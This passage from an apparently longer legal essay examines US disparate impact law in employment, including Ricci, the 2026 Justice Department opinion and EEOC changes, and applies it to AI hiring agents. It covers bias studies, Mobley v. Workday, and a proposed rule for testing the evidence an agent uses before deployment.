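The commuting employer could easily behave like this. Its 10-mile limit gives an impact ratio of 0.67, so the employer could try 12 miles, then 15, and adopt the first limit that raises the ratio above 0.8. The rule would not mention race, but the employer would have chosen it by counting how many people of each race met it.

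The pressure towards quotas is weaker, because an employer that hired equal numbers from each group could still lose a lawsuit over the commuting rule. Spiropoulos's account of employers dropping job requirements to avoid lawsuits suggests that employers do face pressure to change their criteria. But an employer that drops a requirement drops it for applicants of every race.

### The New Haven firefighters

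The conflict reached the Supreme Court in 2009. New Haven, Connecticut, had given written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city had eight vacancies, and its rules required it to fill them from the top ten scorers, all of them white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. When the city threw out the results, white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued.

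The firefighters who sued New Haven won *Ricci v. DeStefano* in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, for the majority, held that the city had acted because of race when it discarded the exam results. An employer may do that to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates were enough to meet the first step of a disparate impact claim against the city, but, as Faegre Drinker (2009) explained, the city also needed strong evidence that it would lose at the second or third. It had none, because the exams were job related and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

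The majority left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. It objected to throwing out the results because of race after candidates had prepared for and taken the test. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let an employer discard a test whenever it had reasonable cause to doubt that the test would survive a claim of disparate impact.

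Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court must decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He thought the law put "a racial thumb on the scales". He suggested that it might be defended as a way to use disparities as evidence to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination. But he said Title VII's provisions arguably swept too broadly for that, because they give employers no good-faith defence.

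### The limits set in 2015 and 2026

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Dallas charity complained that Texas placed too many of its tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but set limits, because it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Defendants must have "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies". Challengers must meet a "robust causality requirement", so that a firm is not held liable for disparities it did not create. Courts should also be careful about remedies that set racial targets.

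Both sides now rely on this 2015 decision. The majority feared quotas, but it also compared the firm's defence to business necessity in employment and valued the law's ability to counteract unconscious prejudice. Unconscious prejudice is not intentional discrimination, so the majority saw disparate impact as more than a way of proving intent.

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court (2026) read a different statute, section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, much more narrowly. Section 2 forbids some voting rules because of their results. To comply with it, Louisiana had drawn a second congressional district where minority voters were a majority. The justices struck down the district as a racial gerrymander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*. They held that section 2 applies only when circumstances give rise to "a strong inference that intentional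 discrimination occurred".

Part of this reasoning does not apply to private employers. Congress passed section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting, and the Court held that a ban on "mere disparate impact" would not enforce that right. For private employers, Title VII rests mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce. But the justices turned section 2 into something close to a test of intent even though Congress had rewritten it to cover results, and they could do the same to Title VII.

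### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The department replied on 9 June that they were not, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office advises the executive branch, and federal agencies treat its opinions as binding. It argued that the provisions survive only if a disparity serves as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and that three corrections are all essential:

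- **Necessity.** A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores, high-school diplomas and similar requirements are job related. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- **Causation.** Challengers must show, from their first filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
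- **Alternatives.** Challengers must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and be equally effective, counting its cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The third correction has the clearest reasoning. An employer that refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may well want the disparity, whereas one that refuses a costlier alternative probably just wants to avoid the cost. But the 1991 Act does not contain the words "equally effective", which the office inserted in square brackets when it quoted the statute.

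The necessity standard is more lenient than the one Congress rejected in 1991. The *Wards Cove* majority at least asked whether a practice served the employer's goals "in a significant way". A presumption in the employer's favour also fits badly with a statute that requires the employer to "demonstrate" necessity. The office's list of requirements presumed to be job-related includes aptitude tests and diplomas, which Duke Power used. The lawyers dealt with *Griggs* by pointing to signs of discriminatory intent, such as the segregated jobs and a test introduced on the day Title VII took effect. But the *Griggs* justices ruled against the company even though they accepted that it may have meant well.

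Here is how the office's reading would apply to the commuting rule:

| Step | Existing law | Justice Department's reading | Result for the 10-mile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | Challengers tie the disparity to a practice | The same, but they must also rule out outside causes | The employer could blame the housing market for where group B lives |
| Justification | The employer proves necessity, which some courts read strictly | Any rational link to a valid purpose is enough | The employer wins in both case one and case two |
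| Alternative | Comparable or equally effective, depending on the court | Equally effective beyond reasonable debate | Shift questions that keep 400 workers might succeed, but 390 would fail |

In case one, distance predicted resignations only because it was correlated with group membership. Selecting nearby workers still raised retention from 70% to 72%, so the rule was "helpful", and selecting without it would be slightly less effective. A reading meant to stop employers from deciding by race would therefore protect a rule that works only as a proxy for race.

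### The attack on the validation rules

The office also concluded that the validation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. It quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who finds the guidelines "incomprehensible" to the typical employer, and pointed to a popular 192-page manual on them. It also objected that the guidelines make employers identify which part of a process caused a disparity, although the statute places that burden on challengers.

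The complaint about cost is partly justified, since a small employer cannot easily run a study that satisfies 34 requirements. But several of those requirements, such as describing how the outcome was measured, would improve any forecast. The Albemarle mill's study failed partly on that point. Under the office's reading, aptitude tests are presumed to be job related, so the mill would have needed no study.

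The office also argued that the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. They require validation only where a practice has an adverse impact, but an employer has to compare results by race to find out whether it has one.

### Replies to the opinion

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarised. They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that concerns effects. They objected that the office relied on Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined, and left out how the *Ricci* majority had reconciled the two kinds of claim. They thought *Callais*, a case about intentionally drawing districts by race, had little to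 do with hiring. They also argued that the office had offered no evidence that the law pushes employers to decide by race.

The rebuttal is strongest on the statutory text and on *Ricci*. If an employer may act on race only when it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, the behaviour that the critics fear is already unlawful under *Ricci*. The rebuttal is weaker on *Callais*, because the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act despite its wording.

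The former officials called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers. They worried that the opinion would encourage employers to use unvalidated screening tools.

Rejected applicants or state agencies could still sue an employer that stops validating its tests, and a judge would not have to accept the Justice Department's view of necessity. Title VII protects employers who relied in good faith on written EEOC guidance, as Amundsen Davis (2026) noted. The Justice Department's opinion is not EEOC guidance, but employers might try to use that defence if the EEOC formally adopted the opinion.

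### What followed the executive order

The opinion helped carry out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order, as the Justice Department quoted it, objected to "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money, and HUD cited that change in proposing to do the same. The Labor Department sent a similar rule to the White House in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

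The EEOC dropped disparate impact from its enforcement priorities in June, days before the Justice Department's opinion. It then withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026). In October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on criminal records, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to it.

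The commission does not appear to have withdrawn the Uniform Guidelines by early December 2026. Its agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360 reported that by 20 October the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal hiring, has already removed the guidelines from its regulations but still requires tests to be job related and based on sound job analysis.

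Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the government's instructions for proving validity, but employers would still have to prove it. The guidelines were issued jointly, and the EEOC's notice says that its action would not change how other agencies apply them. Judges may keep using the guidelines' principles, which psychologists and earlier court decisions helped shape.

### Choosing between two equally accurate models

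Developers usually have several models to choose from, so they face this dispute more often than New Haven did. The shift questions are as accurate as the distance rule but select 272 people from group A instead of 300, so at least 28 members of group A would pass under the distance rule but fail under the questions. If the employer chose the questions because of those figures, it may have discriminated against them.

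The Office of Legal Counsel seems to think the test pushes firms to decide by race. It wrote that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet under the office's third correction, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Read literally, the opinion could leave the employer liable whichever rule it chose, and the office did not explain how to avoid this.

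*Ricci* suggests that an employer can avoid this problem by choosing its rule before it scores the applicants. An employer that compares the two rules on past records and adopts the shift questions for everyone who applies later is designing a test. If it instead scores this month's applicants by distance, dislikes the racial result and scores them again, it is doing roughly what New Haven did. The distinction is harder to apply to a vendor that updates its model every week while applications are open, although applicants who have never seen a model have less reason to expect the vendor to keep it.

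The employer's position also depends on how good the alternative is. If the questions keep as many workers as the distance rule, the employer has a strong argument that refusing to use them would make it liable, which is the evidence *Ricci* requires. If the questions keep only 390, that evidence is much weaker in a court that insists on equal effectiveness.

Among equally accurate models, Fagan would instead choose the one that relies less on proxies. This is often also the model with the smaller racial gap, but the reason for choosing it is different. In case one, an employer that drops distance stops sorting people by race, and it is hard to see how that wrongs group A. In case two, distance predicts resignations within both groups, so an employer that drops it only to narrow the racial gap is more exposed to Scalia's objection. Checking whether a factor predicts resignations within each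 group therefore helps to answer the constitutional question as well as the statistical one.

### Race data in testing and in deciding

An employer can use data on race at several points, and the legal risk rises as the data come closer to the decision about a particular applicant:

| Use of the data | Commuting example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring results | Compare pass rates and resignations by group | Lawful |
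| Choosing among finished models | Adopt the shift questions for future applicants | Probably lawful as test design, though the 2026 opinion casts doubt on it |
| Training | Penalise a model for unequal selection rates | Disputed |
| Scoring applicants | Allow group B 15 miles and group A only 10 | Unlawful, because the 1991 Act bans different cutoffs by race |

The last row also limits giving a model each applicant's group, which Gillis found could reduce disparities in lending. In hiring, such a model could treat two people with the same address differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment even if the forecasts improve.

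Scholars disagree most about training. Fagan cites Pauline Kim's view that some ways of removing bias from algorithms are not discrimination and need no special justification. He contrasts this with the views of Jason Bent, who thinks such methods must meet the legal standards for affirmative action, and of Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who point out that the methods necessarily take race into account. Kim has a good argument where developers use group data to correct an error, such as supervisors' unduly low ratings of group B. A penalty for unequal selection rates is harder to defend, because it applies regardless of what caused the gap. A model trained under it could learn to favour a neighbourhood only because group B lives there, which would make the neighbourhood a proxy that works in group B's favour.

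A firm can keep the data out of its decisions by giving them to a separate tester, who reports the gaps to the developers but never gives the scoring system an applicant's group. Lucas objects to collecting such data at all. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that it has required from larger employers since 1966. According to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026), Lucas said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate. Civil rights organisations replied that the commission would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination.

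Those reports cover people who already have jobs, so they would show little about whom a model rejects. The commission's separate plan to end the record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines matters more, because those rules require employers to keep records that let them analyse selection procedures by race and sex. Without such records, the commuting employer could not tell case one from case two. A white applicant also could not show that a model worked against white people, although the Office of Legal Counsel insists that disparate impact law protects majority groups equally.

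## What changes when an AI agent selects its own evidence

Duke Power's diploma requirement, the 10-mile rule and Upstart's model all used facts that someone had decided to collect about every applicant. An AI agent built on a language model doesn't need anyone to choose those facts in advance. An employer can give it a job advertisement, a folder of applications and an instruction such as "shortlist the people most likely to stay a year", and let it choose the evidence.

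| | Scoring model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The same columns for everyone | Whatever the application contains, plus whatever the agent finds by searching |
| Weights | One formula | Can differ from person to person |
| Source of the correlations | Usually records of past workers or borrowers | Largely the text the model was trained on |
| Group membership | Spread thinly over many columns | Often plain from a name, a college or a turn of phrase |
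| Same file twice | Same score | Possibly a different answer |

The evidence in the third row is the hardest to validate. The employer with the commuting rule could check it against its own records of who stayed. If an agent associates long commutes with quitting because thousands of articles and forum posts link the two, there is no table of workers behind that association to check.

Language models also recognise some groups easily. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added names, pronouns, affiliations and languages to anonymous résumés and asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

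### One application, step by step

Suppose the employer in case two drops its 10-mile rule and hands the applications to an agent. Ruth applies again.

1. The agent reads the instruction, which doesn't mention distance. It has to turn "likely to stay" into particular things to look for, and this is where associations from the training text first enter.
2. It reads Ruth's résumé and finds her college, an eight-month gap between jobs and a line about her church choir. Gaps may well predict quitting, but some of them reflect illness or childbirth.
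3. It searches the web, finds her address and estimates a 55-minute bus journey. For another applicant it might find nothing, or find a different person with the same name.
4. It weighs what it has found. The journey may count heavily against Ruth and hardly at all against a neighbour who once kept a distant job for six years.
5. It writes a reason: "Good skills, but the long commute is a retention risk."

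Step 4 could satisfy Eidelson better than the old rule did, because an agent can read a work history that a distance limit ignores. Step 3 is riskier, because neither Ruth nor the employer knows what the agent will find. A pending California lawsuit makes a similar complaint about a hiring system. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI ranked applicants by "likelihood of success" using personal information it gathered from unverified outside sources without their knowledge.

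### Searching for some people and not others

An agent can also create a disparity by looking harder at one group. Suppose applicants no longer give their addresses, and the agent looks one up only when something in the résumé prompts it to. It happens to do so for all 200 distant applicants in group B but for only 50 of the 100 in group A. It rejects everyone it finds to be distant and passes everyone else:

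| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Looked up and rejected | 50 | 200 |
| Passed | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Passed applicants who would stay a year | 77% | 80% |

The impact ratio falls from 0.67 under the old rule to 0.57. Yet the check for a proxy finds nothing wrong, because each rejected applicant does live far away and distance does predict quitting within both groups. The results also look respectable, since 78% of the 550 people who pass would stay, compared with 72.5% of all 800 applicants.

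In the last row of the table, group B's successful applicants are slightly more reliable than group A's, which hints that they faced a higher bar. But the difference is less than one standard error, so the employer could easily miss it. The agent's search log would show the problem immediately, because the agent looked up 100% of one group's distant applicants and 50% of the other's.

### What happens when researchers swap the names

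Most experiments use a method from studies of human employers, in which researchers send out pairs of applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 language models, using 6,006 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

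A pair reveals a preference only when its two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with Fortune 500 employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On sex, ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either test.

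These gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. A difference of three points brings the impact ratio below 0.8 only if fewer than 15% of the favoured group pass. But the test was very different from an agent's work. The models saw a short, fixed profile and could not search or explain their answers, and the researchers turned off hidden reasoning where they could.

More detailed material can widen the gaps between groups of candidates. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

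Name swaps also miss disparate impact, because they change only the name and keep the other evidence the same. If Gao and colleagues had run their test on the 10-mile rule, both members of each pair would have had the same address, and the test would have found no bias. A null result means that the model doesn't respond to the name. Testing whether the other evidence disadvantages one group more than another requires real applicants.

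### Salaries, adjectives and prompts

The direction of a bias can depend on which question the model answers. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills identical. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, acted as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. They estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale.

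The male version got the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model. The newer models in the name-swap study mostly favored women for interviews, but these models assigned women lower salaries. The two studies used different résumés and only some of the same models, but an employer that used one system for both tasks could have a disparity against men in interview selection and against women in pay.

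Names were only part of the reason. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés, the researchers separated the two influences:

| Changed from female to male | Regular recruiter | Senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| Name, title and pronouns only | Salary rose in 3 of 4 models | Salary rose in 1 of 4 models |
| Descriptive words only | Salary rose in 4 of 4 models | Salary rose in 4 of 4 models |

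Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The adjectives were unrelated to anyone's qualifications. People describe men and women differently, and men and women often describe themselves differently, so a model that rewards "decisive" will disadvantage women even if it never sees a name.

Other small changes also affect results. Keita and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions an experiment in which acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the same request. It also mentions experiments in which results changed after edits unrelated to anyone's identity, or differed between identical requests. An employer that validates an agent with one wording of its instruction has therefore validated only that wording. The two forms of the Wonderlic in *Albemarle* raised a similar problem.

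*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring. It found significant demographic biases in the language models but concluded that a well-designed system can be both accurate and fair. That conclusion would matter at the third step, where challengers need an alternative.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

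Unlike most scoring models, an agent can explain each decision in fluent English. The explanation is useful evidence only if it matches what caused the decision, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the rationales described female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for drive, largely echoing adjectives the researchers had planted. Changing only the name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in several models but rarely altered this choice of words significantly, so comparing the tone of the rationales would usually not have revealed the effect on salary. The researchers measured only tone, not whether the rationales named the true causes.

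An employer can test a reason directly by changing one fact at a time and running the agent again. Because the same file can produce different answers, it needs many runs. Suppose the agent rejected Ruth and cited her commute, and the employer runs each version of her file 200 times:

| Version of the file | Times shortlisted |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 (30%) |
| Address two miles from the site | 70 (35%) |
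| Name more common in group A | 110 (55%) |

The standard error of a difference between two versions is about five percentage points. Moving Ruth's address closer raised her chances by about one standard error, which could be luck, while changing her name raised them by five standard errors. Her commute is long, as the agent wrote, but it had little to do with the rejection.

The test is harder to run once the agent can search. If it looks Ruth up under a new name, it finds a stranger or nobody. The employer would have to save the original search results, change the name throughout and give them to the agent again. Researchers who test a searching agent with invented applicants face the same difficulty, which may be one reason the published experiments mostly use only résumés.

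A false reason would not necessarily cause an employer to lose a hiring case, because under *El* the employer can rely on statistics gathered for the lawsuit. In lending, however, a false reason in a rejection notice is itself a violation, so a lender would take a considerable risk by copying an agent's explanation into its notices without testing it.

### Whether an agent is one practice

Title VII requires challengers to prove that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparity. Ruth's lawyers could identify the practice as the agent itself, its web searches, the employer's instruction, or the association between career gaps and quitting. They would struggle to prove that the association caused a disparity, because the agent may have used it for some applicants and not others.

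The 1991 Act's exception for elements "not capable of separation for analysis" could let a court treat the whole agent as one practice. Plaintiffs would then not have to identify which part of its process caused the disparity. The employer could reply that the parts can be separated, because it can turn off the searches, hide the addresses or reword the instruction, then run the applications again and see whether the disparity changes. But it would have to produce those tests, which may reveal problems such as the agent looking up some applicants more than others. If the employer instead argues that nobody can tell what influenced the agent, it concedes that the exception applies.

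Challengers may not need to show which piece of evidence caused the disparity. The workers in *Griggs* attacked the Wonderlic as a single test and did not have to show which questions Black applicants got wrong. The official memorandum on the 1991 Act also allows courts to treat "functionally-integrated" parts of one criterion as one practice, such as the height and weight rules in *Dothard*. In *Watson*, a bank's supervisors promoted people on their own judgment, with no fixed criteria, and the Supreme Court held that disparate impact law covers such discretion. An AI agent resembles both the test and the supervisor, so a judge would probably accept it as one practice.

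That would help Ruth's lawyers at the first step but could hurt them at the second. In the example, the agent as a whole raised retention from 72.5% to 78%, and the employer would defend it with that figure. The employer could not defend the uneven searching on its own, because looking up everybody's address would have given 80% retention and a smaller disparity. The lawyers could still win at the third step by proposing that the agent look up everybody's address, provided they had seen the search log.

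### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit over AI hiring tools has already tested part of this issue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024, when the court found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging (Proskauer, 2024). His second complaint mostly survived. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as a specific employment practice (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday had objected that the tools vary between employers, but Lin held that Mobley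 had plausibly alleged a common component, given his rejections across many industries. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday also argued that the law does not cover software vendors. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, where "agent" is the legal term for someone to whom the employer has delegated part of its own work. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to its software the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

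By that reasoning, a vendor whose system picks its own evidence is less like a spreadsheet vendor than one whose system applies the employer's criteria. The position is less clear for a company that only supplies a general language model when the employer writes the instructions.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

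The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" but left Workday free to show later that the system does not work uniformly. The main tool in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement and grades the match from "strong" to "low". It is therefore closer to a scoring model than to an agent that searches for evidence.

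In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, although two appeals courts have held otherwise. On 22 June she also allowed claims under California law and a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

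*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Workday's statement to Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This answers a charge of using race directly, but not a claim about proxies, since a career gap can look like a fact about qualifications and still be a proxy for a protected trait.

The latest filings return to the question of what counts as one practice. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarised its arguments:

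- The three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

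The first argument is strong against a single nationwide case, because three tools with different training are hard to call one practice, though each could be a practice by itself. The third is weaker than it sounds, because Lin reasoned in her May 2025 order that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone by itself. The last argument would damage the plaintiffs' case on causation if the employers were comparable, but most applicants get rejections or silence from most employers, so similar stories are weak evidence of the pass rates.

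Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No ruling has yet reached the second step, so no court has decided whether Workday's features are job related or necessary. The age claim would not settle that question, because the age law lets an employer defend itself by proving it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier than proving business necessity. Only the other claims, such as those about race and sex, could lead to a ruling on what justifies an AI screening tool under the stricter test.

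## Using the test as a rule for AI agents' evidence

In 2017, Derek Mobley began applying to employers that use Workday's software, and no court has yet decided whether the software's criteria are justified. An employer could ask whether an agent's criteria are justified before the agent judges any real applicant. New Jersey already allows challenges at that stage. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) define a practice as having a disparate impact if it "actually or predictably" harms a protected group disproportionately. People can therefore challenge a hiring tool once the employer has approved or announced it, but not while managers are still debating it.

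The rule below puts existing legal duties and scholars' proposals in the order of the three-step test and adds some steps to deal with agents. No legislature has adopted it, and no scholar has proposed it as a whole.

### A rule to apply before deployment

1. Write down the outcome the agent should forecast, and log every kind of evidence it reads or searches for about each person.
2. Run the agent several times on the files of past workers whose outcomes the employer knows, and compare the pass rates of each group.
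3. If one group passes much less often, remove one kind of evidence at a time and run the agent again. Flag any kind whose removal raises the impact ratio.
4. Prove that each flagged kind predicts the outcome within each group.
5. Search for another way to get an equally good forecast with a smaller disparity.
6. Allow, limit or bar each kind of evidence, then test the whole agent again. Repeat the process whenever the model or its instructions change.

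To find out which evidence changed an agent's decision, the employer has to remove evidence and rerun the agent. A log shows only what the agent read, and the experiments on agents suggest that its written reasons may not match what changed the decision.

Suppose the employer in case two tries this on the original applications of its 800 past workers, whom it hired without screening. The log from the first run shows that the agent again looked up distant workers more often in group B than in group A, so before going on, the employer makes it look up everyone. New Jersey's guidance on automated tools treats uneven use as a source of discrimination in itself. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes the Lead on AI Accountability in the Workplace*, the guidance covers tools that a firm uses for members of one protected class but not another.

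In the next run, the agent rejects anyone who left their previous job within a year, has a career gap of at least six months, or has a long commute. These facts are unrelated to one another within each group.

| Evidence removed | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 30% | 0.56 |
| Left previous job within a year | 67.5% | 37.5% | 0.56 |
| Career gap | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
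| Long journey | 72% | 60% | 0.83 |

Leaving a job early counts against a fifth of each group, so removing this evidence does not change the ratio. The employer can let the AI agent use it without further proof.

Career gaps count against 40 people in group A and 100 in group B. Across both groups, 71% of workers with a gap stayed a year, compared with 73% of those without one. But within each group, the rate was the same with or without a gap, at 75% in group A and 70% in group B. A gap is only a proxy for group membership here, so the employer bars its use as evidence.

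Only 40 workers in group A had a gap, so the standard error of that comparison is about seven percentage points. The data could easily fail to show a real difference of ten points. Under the rule, the employer has the burden of persuasion, so it would have to collect more evidence before letting the agent count gaps.

Long journeys do predict resignations in both groups, by 20 points, so the employer looks for alternatives. Half of the distant workers in each group had once kept another job with a long commute for at least two years, and 80% of them stayed, compared with 40% of the rest. The employer compares four ways of screening on journeys alone:

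| Instruction to the agent | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Share of those passed who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject for any long journey | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 80% |
| Ignore journeys | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 72.5% |
| Ask about shifts instead | 68% | 57% | 0.84 | 80% |
| Reject for a long journey only if the person has never kept a distant job | 87.5% | 75% | 0.86 | 80% |

The last instruction retains workers as well as the original does and has a smaller disparity, so the employer limits the evidence. The agent may count a long journey against someone only if they have no record of coping with one. Ruth has such a record, so she passes. The rule still rejects 100 people from group B and 50 from group A, but it now rejects 40 reliable workers from group B instead of 120.

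With gaps barred as evidence and journeys limited, the agent passes 70% of group A and 60% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.86. The employer still has to test the finished agent, because an agent can reconstruct barred evidence from what remains. For example, the dates of Ruth's jobs reveal any gap between them. If a large disparity persists and no single kind of evidence explains it, the employer should have to justify the agent as a whole or stop using it.

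Once the agent is in use, the employer will see outcomes only for people the agent passes. The employer could let through a random one in 20 of those the agent would reject, about 14 of every 800 applicants, and track how long the people hired from that group stay. Over several years, the employer would learn whether, for example, a new railway line had made the journey rule obsolete.

Few employers have 800 workers whom they hired without screening. A small firm would have to rely on the developer's trials, which would use pooled records from many employers and might not match the firm's own jobs. A judge could object to pooled records for that reason, as the Third Circuit did to the Anne Arundel police study in *Lanning*.

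### Who has to prove what

The developer of an agent knows how it works, while the employer that deploys it knows the job and has the applications. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, divides some duties along this line. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limits are, and must notify them of significant updates. Both must keep records for three years.

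| Party | Burden under the rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Describe the system and its updates, and build the evidence log | The Colorado General Assembly requires the descriptions; the log is part of the construction |
| Deployer | Run the trial, prove that flagged evidence predicts within each group, and show a search for alternatives | Kim proposes a burden of proving validity, and Black and colleagues a duty to search; testing each kind of evidence is part of the construction |
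| Auditor | Hold the data on group membership and repeat a sample of the tests | Part of the construction, modelled on Upstart's monitor |
| Applicant | Show a disparity in results, and propose an alternative if the deployer missed one | Title VII, without the need to name the piece of evidence responsible |

Under Title VII and New Jersey's employment rules, the challenger must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In housing and home lending, however, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights makes the firm prove that none exists, as the Mortgage Bankers Association complained. Nobody could literally prove that about a model with thousands of possible variants, but the rules let the firm meet the burden with a record of the options it considered and its reasons for the one it chose. The rule for agents uses the same approach, and the table of four instructions above is the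 kind of record an employer would keep.

Under New Jersey's guidance, an employer can be liable for a tool that someone else built, even if the employer does not understand how it works. Colorado divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their share of the fault. A developer is liable there only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. An employer that gave its applications to a general chatbot against the developer's terms would probably be solely liable. Colorado also voids contract terms that shift a firm's liability for its own discrimination to the other firm. California's regulators left the liability of developers to the legislature, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

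### The case that existing law is enough

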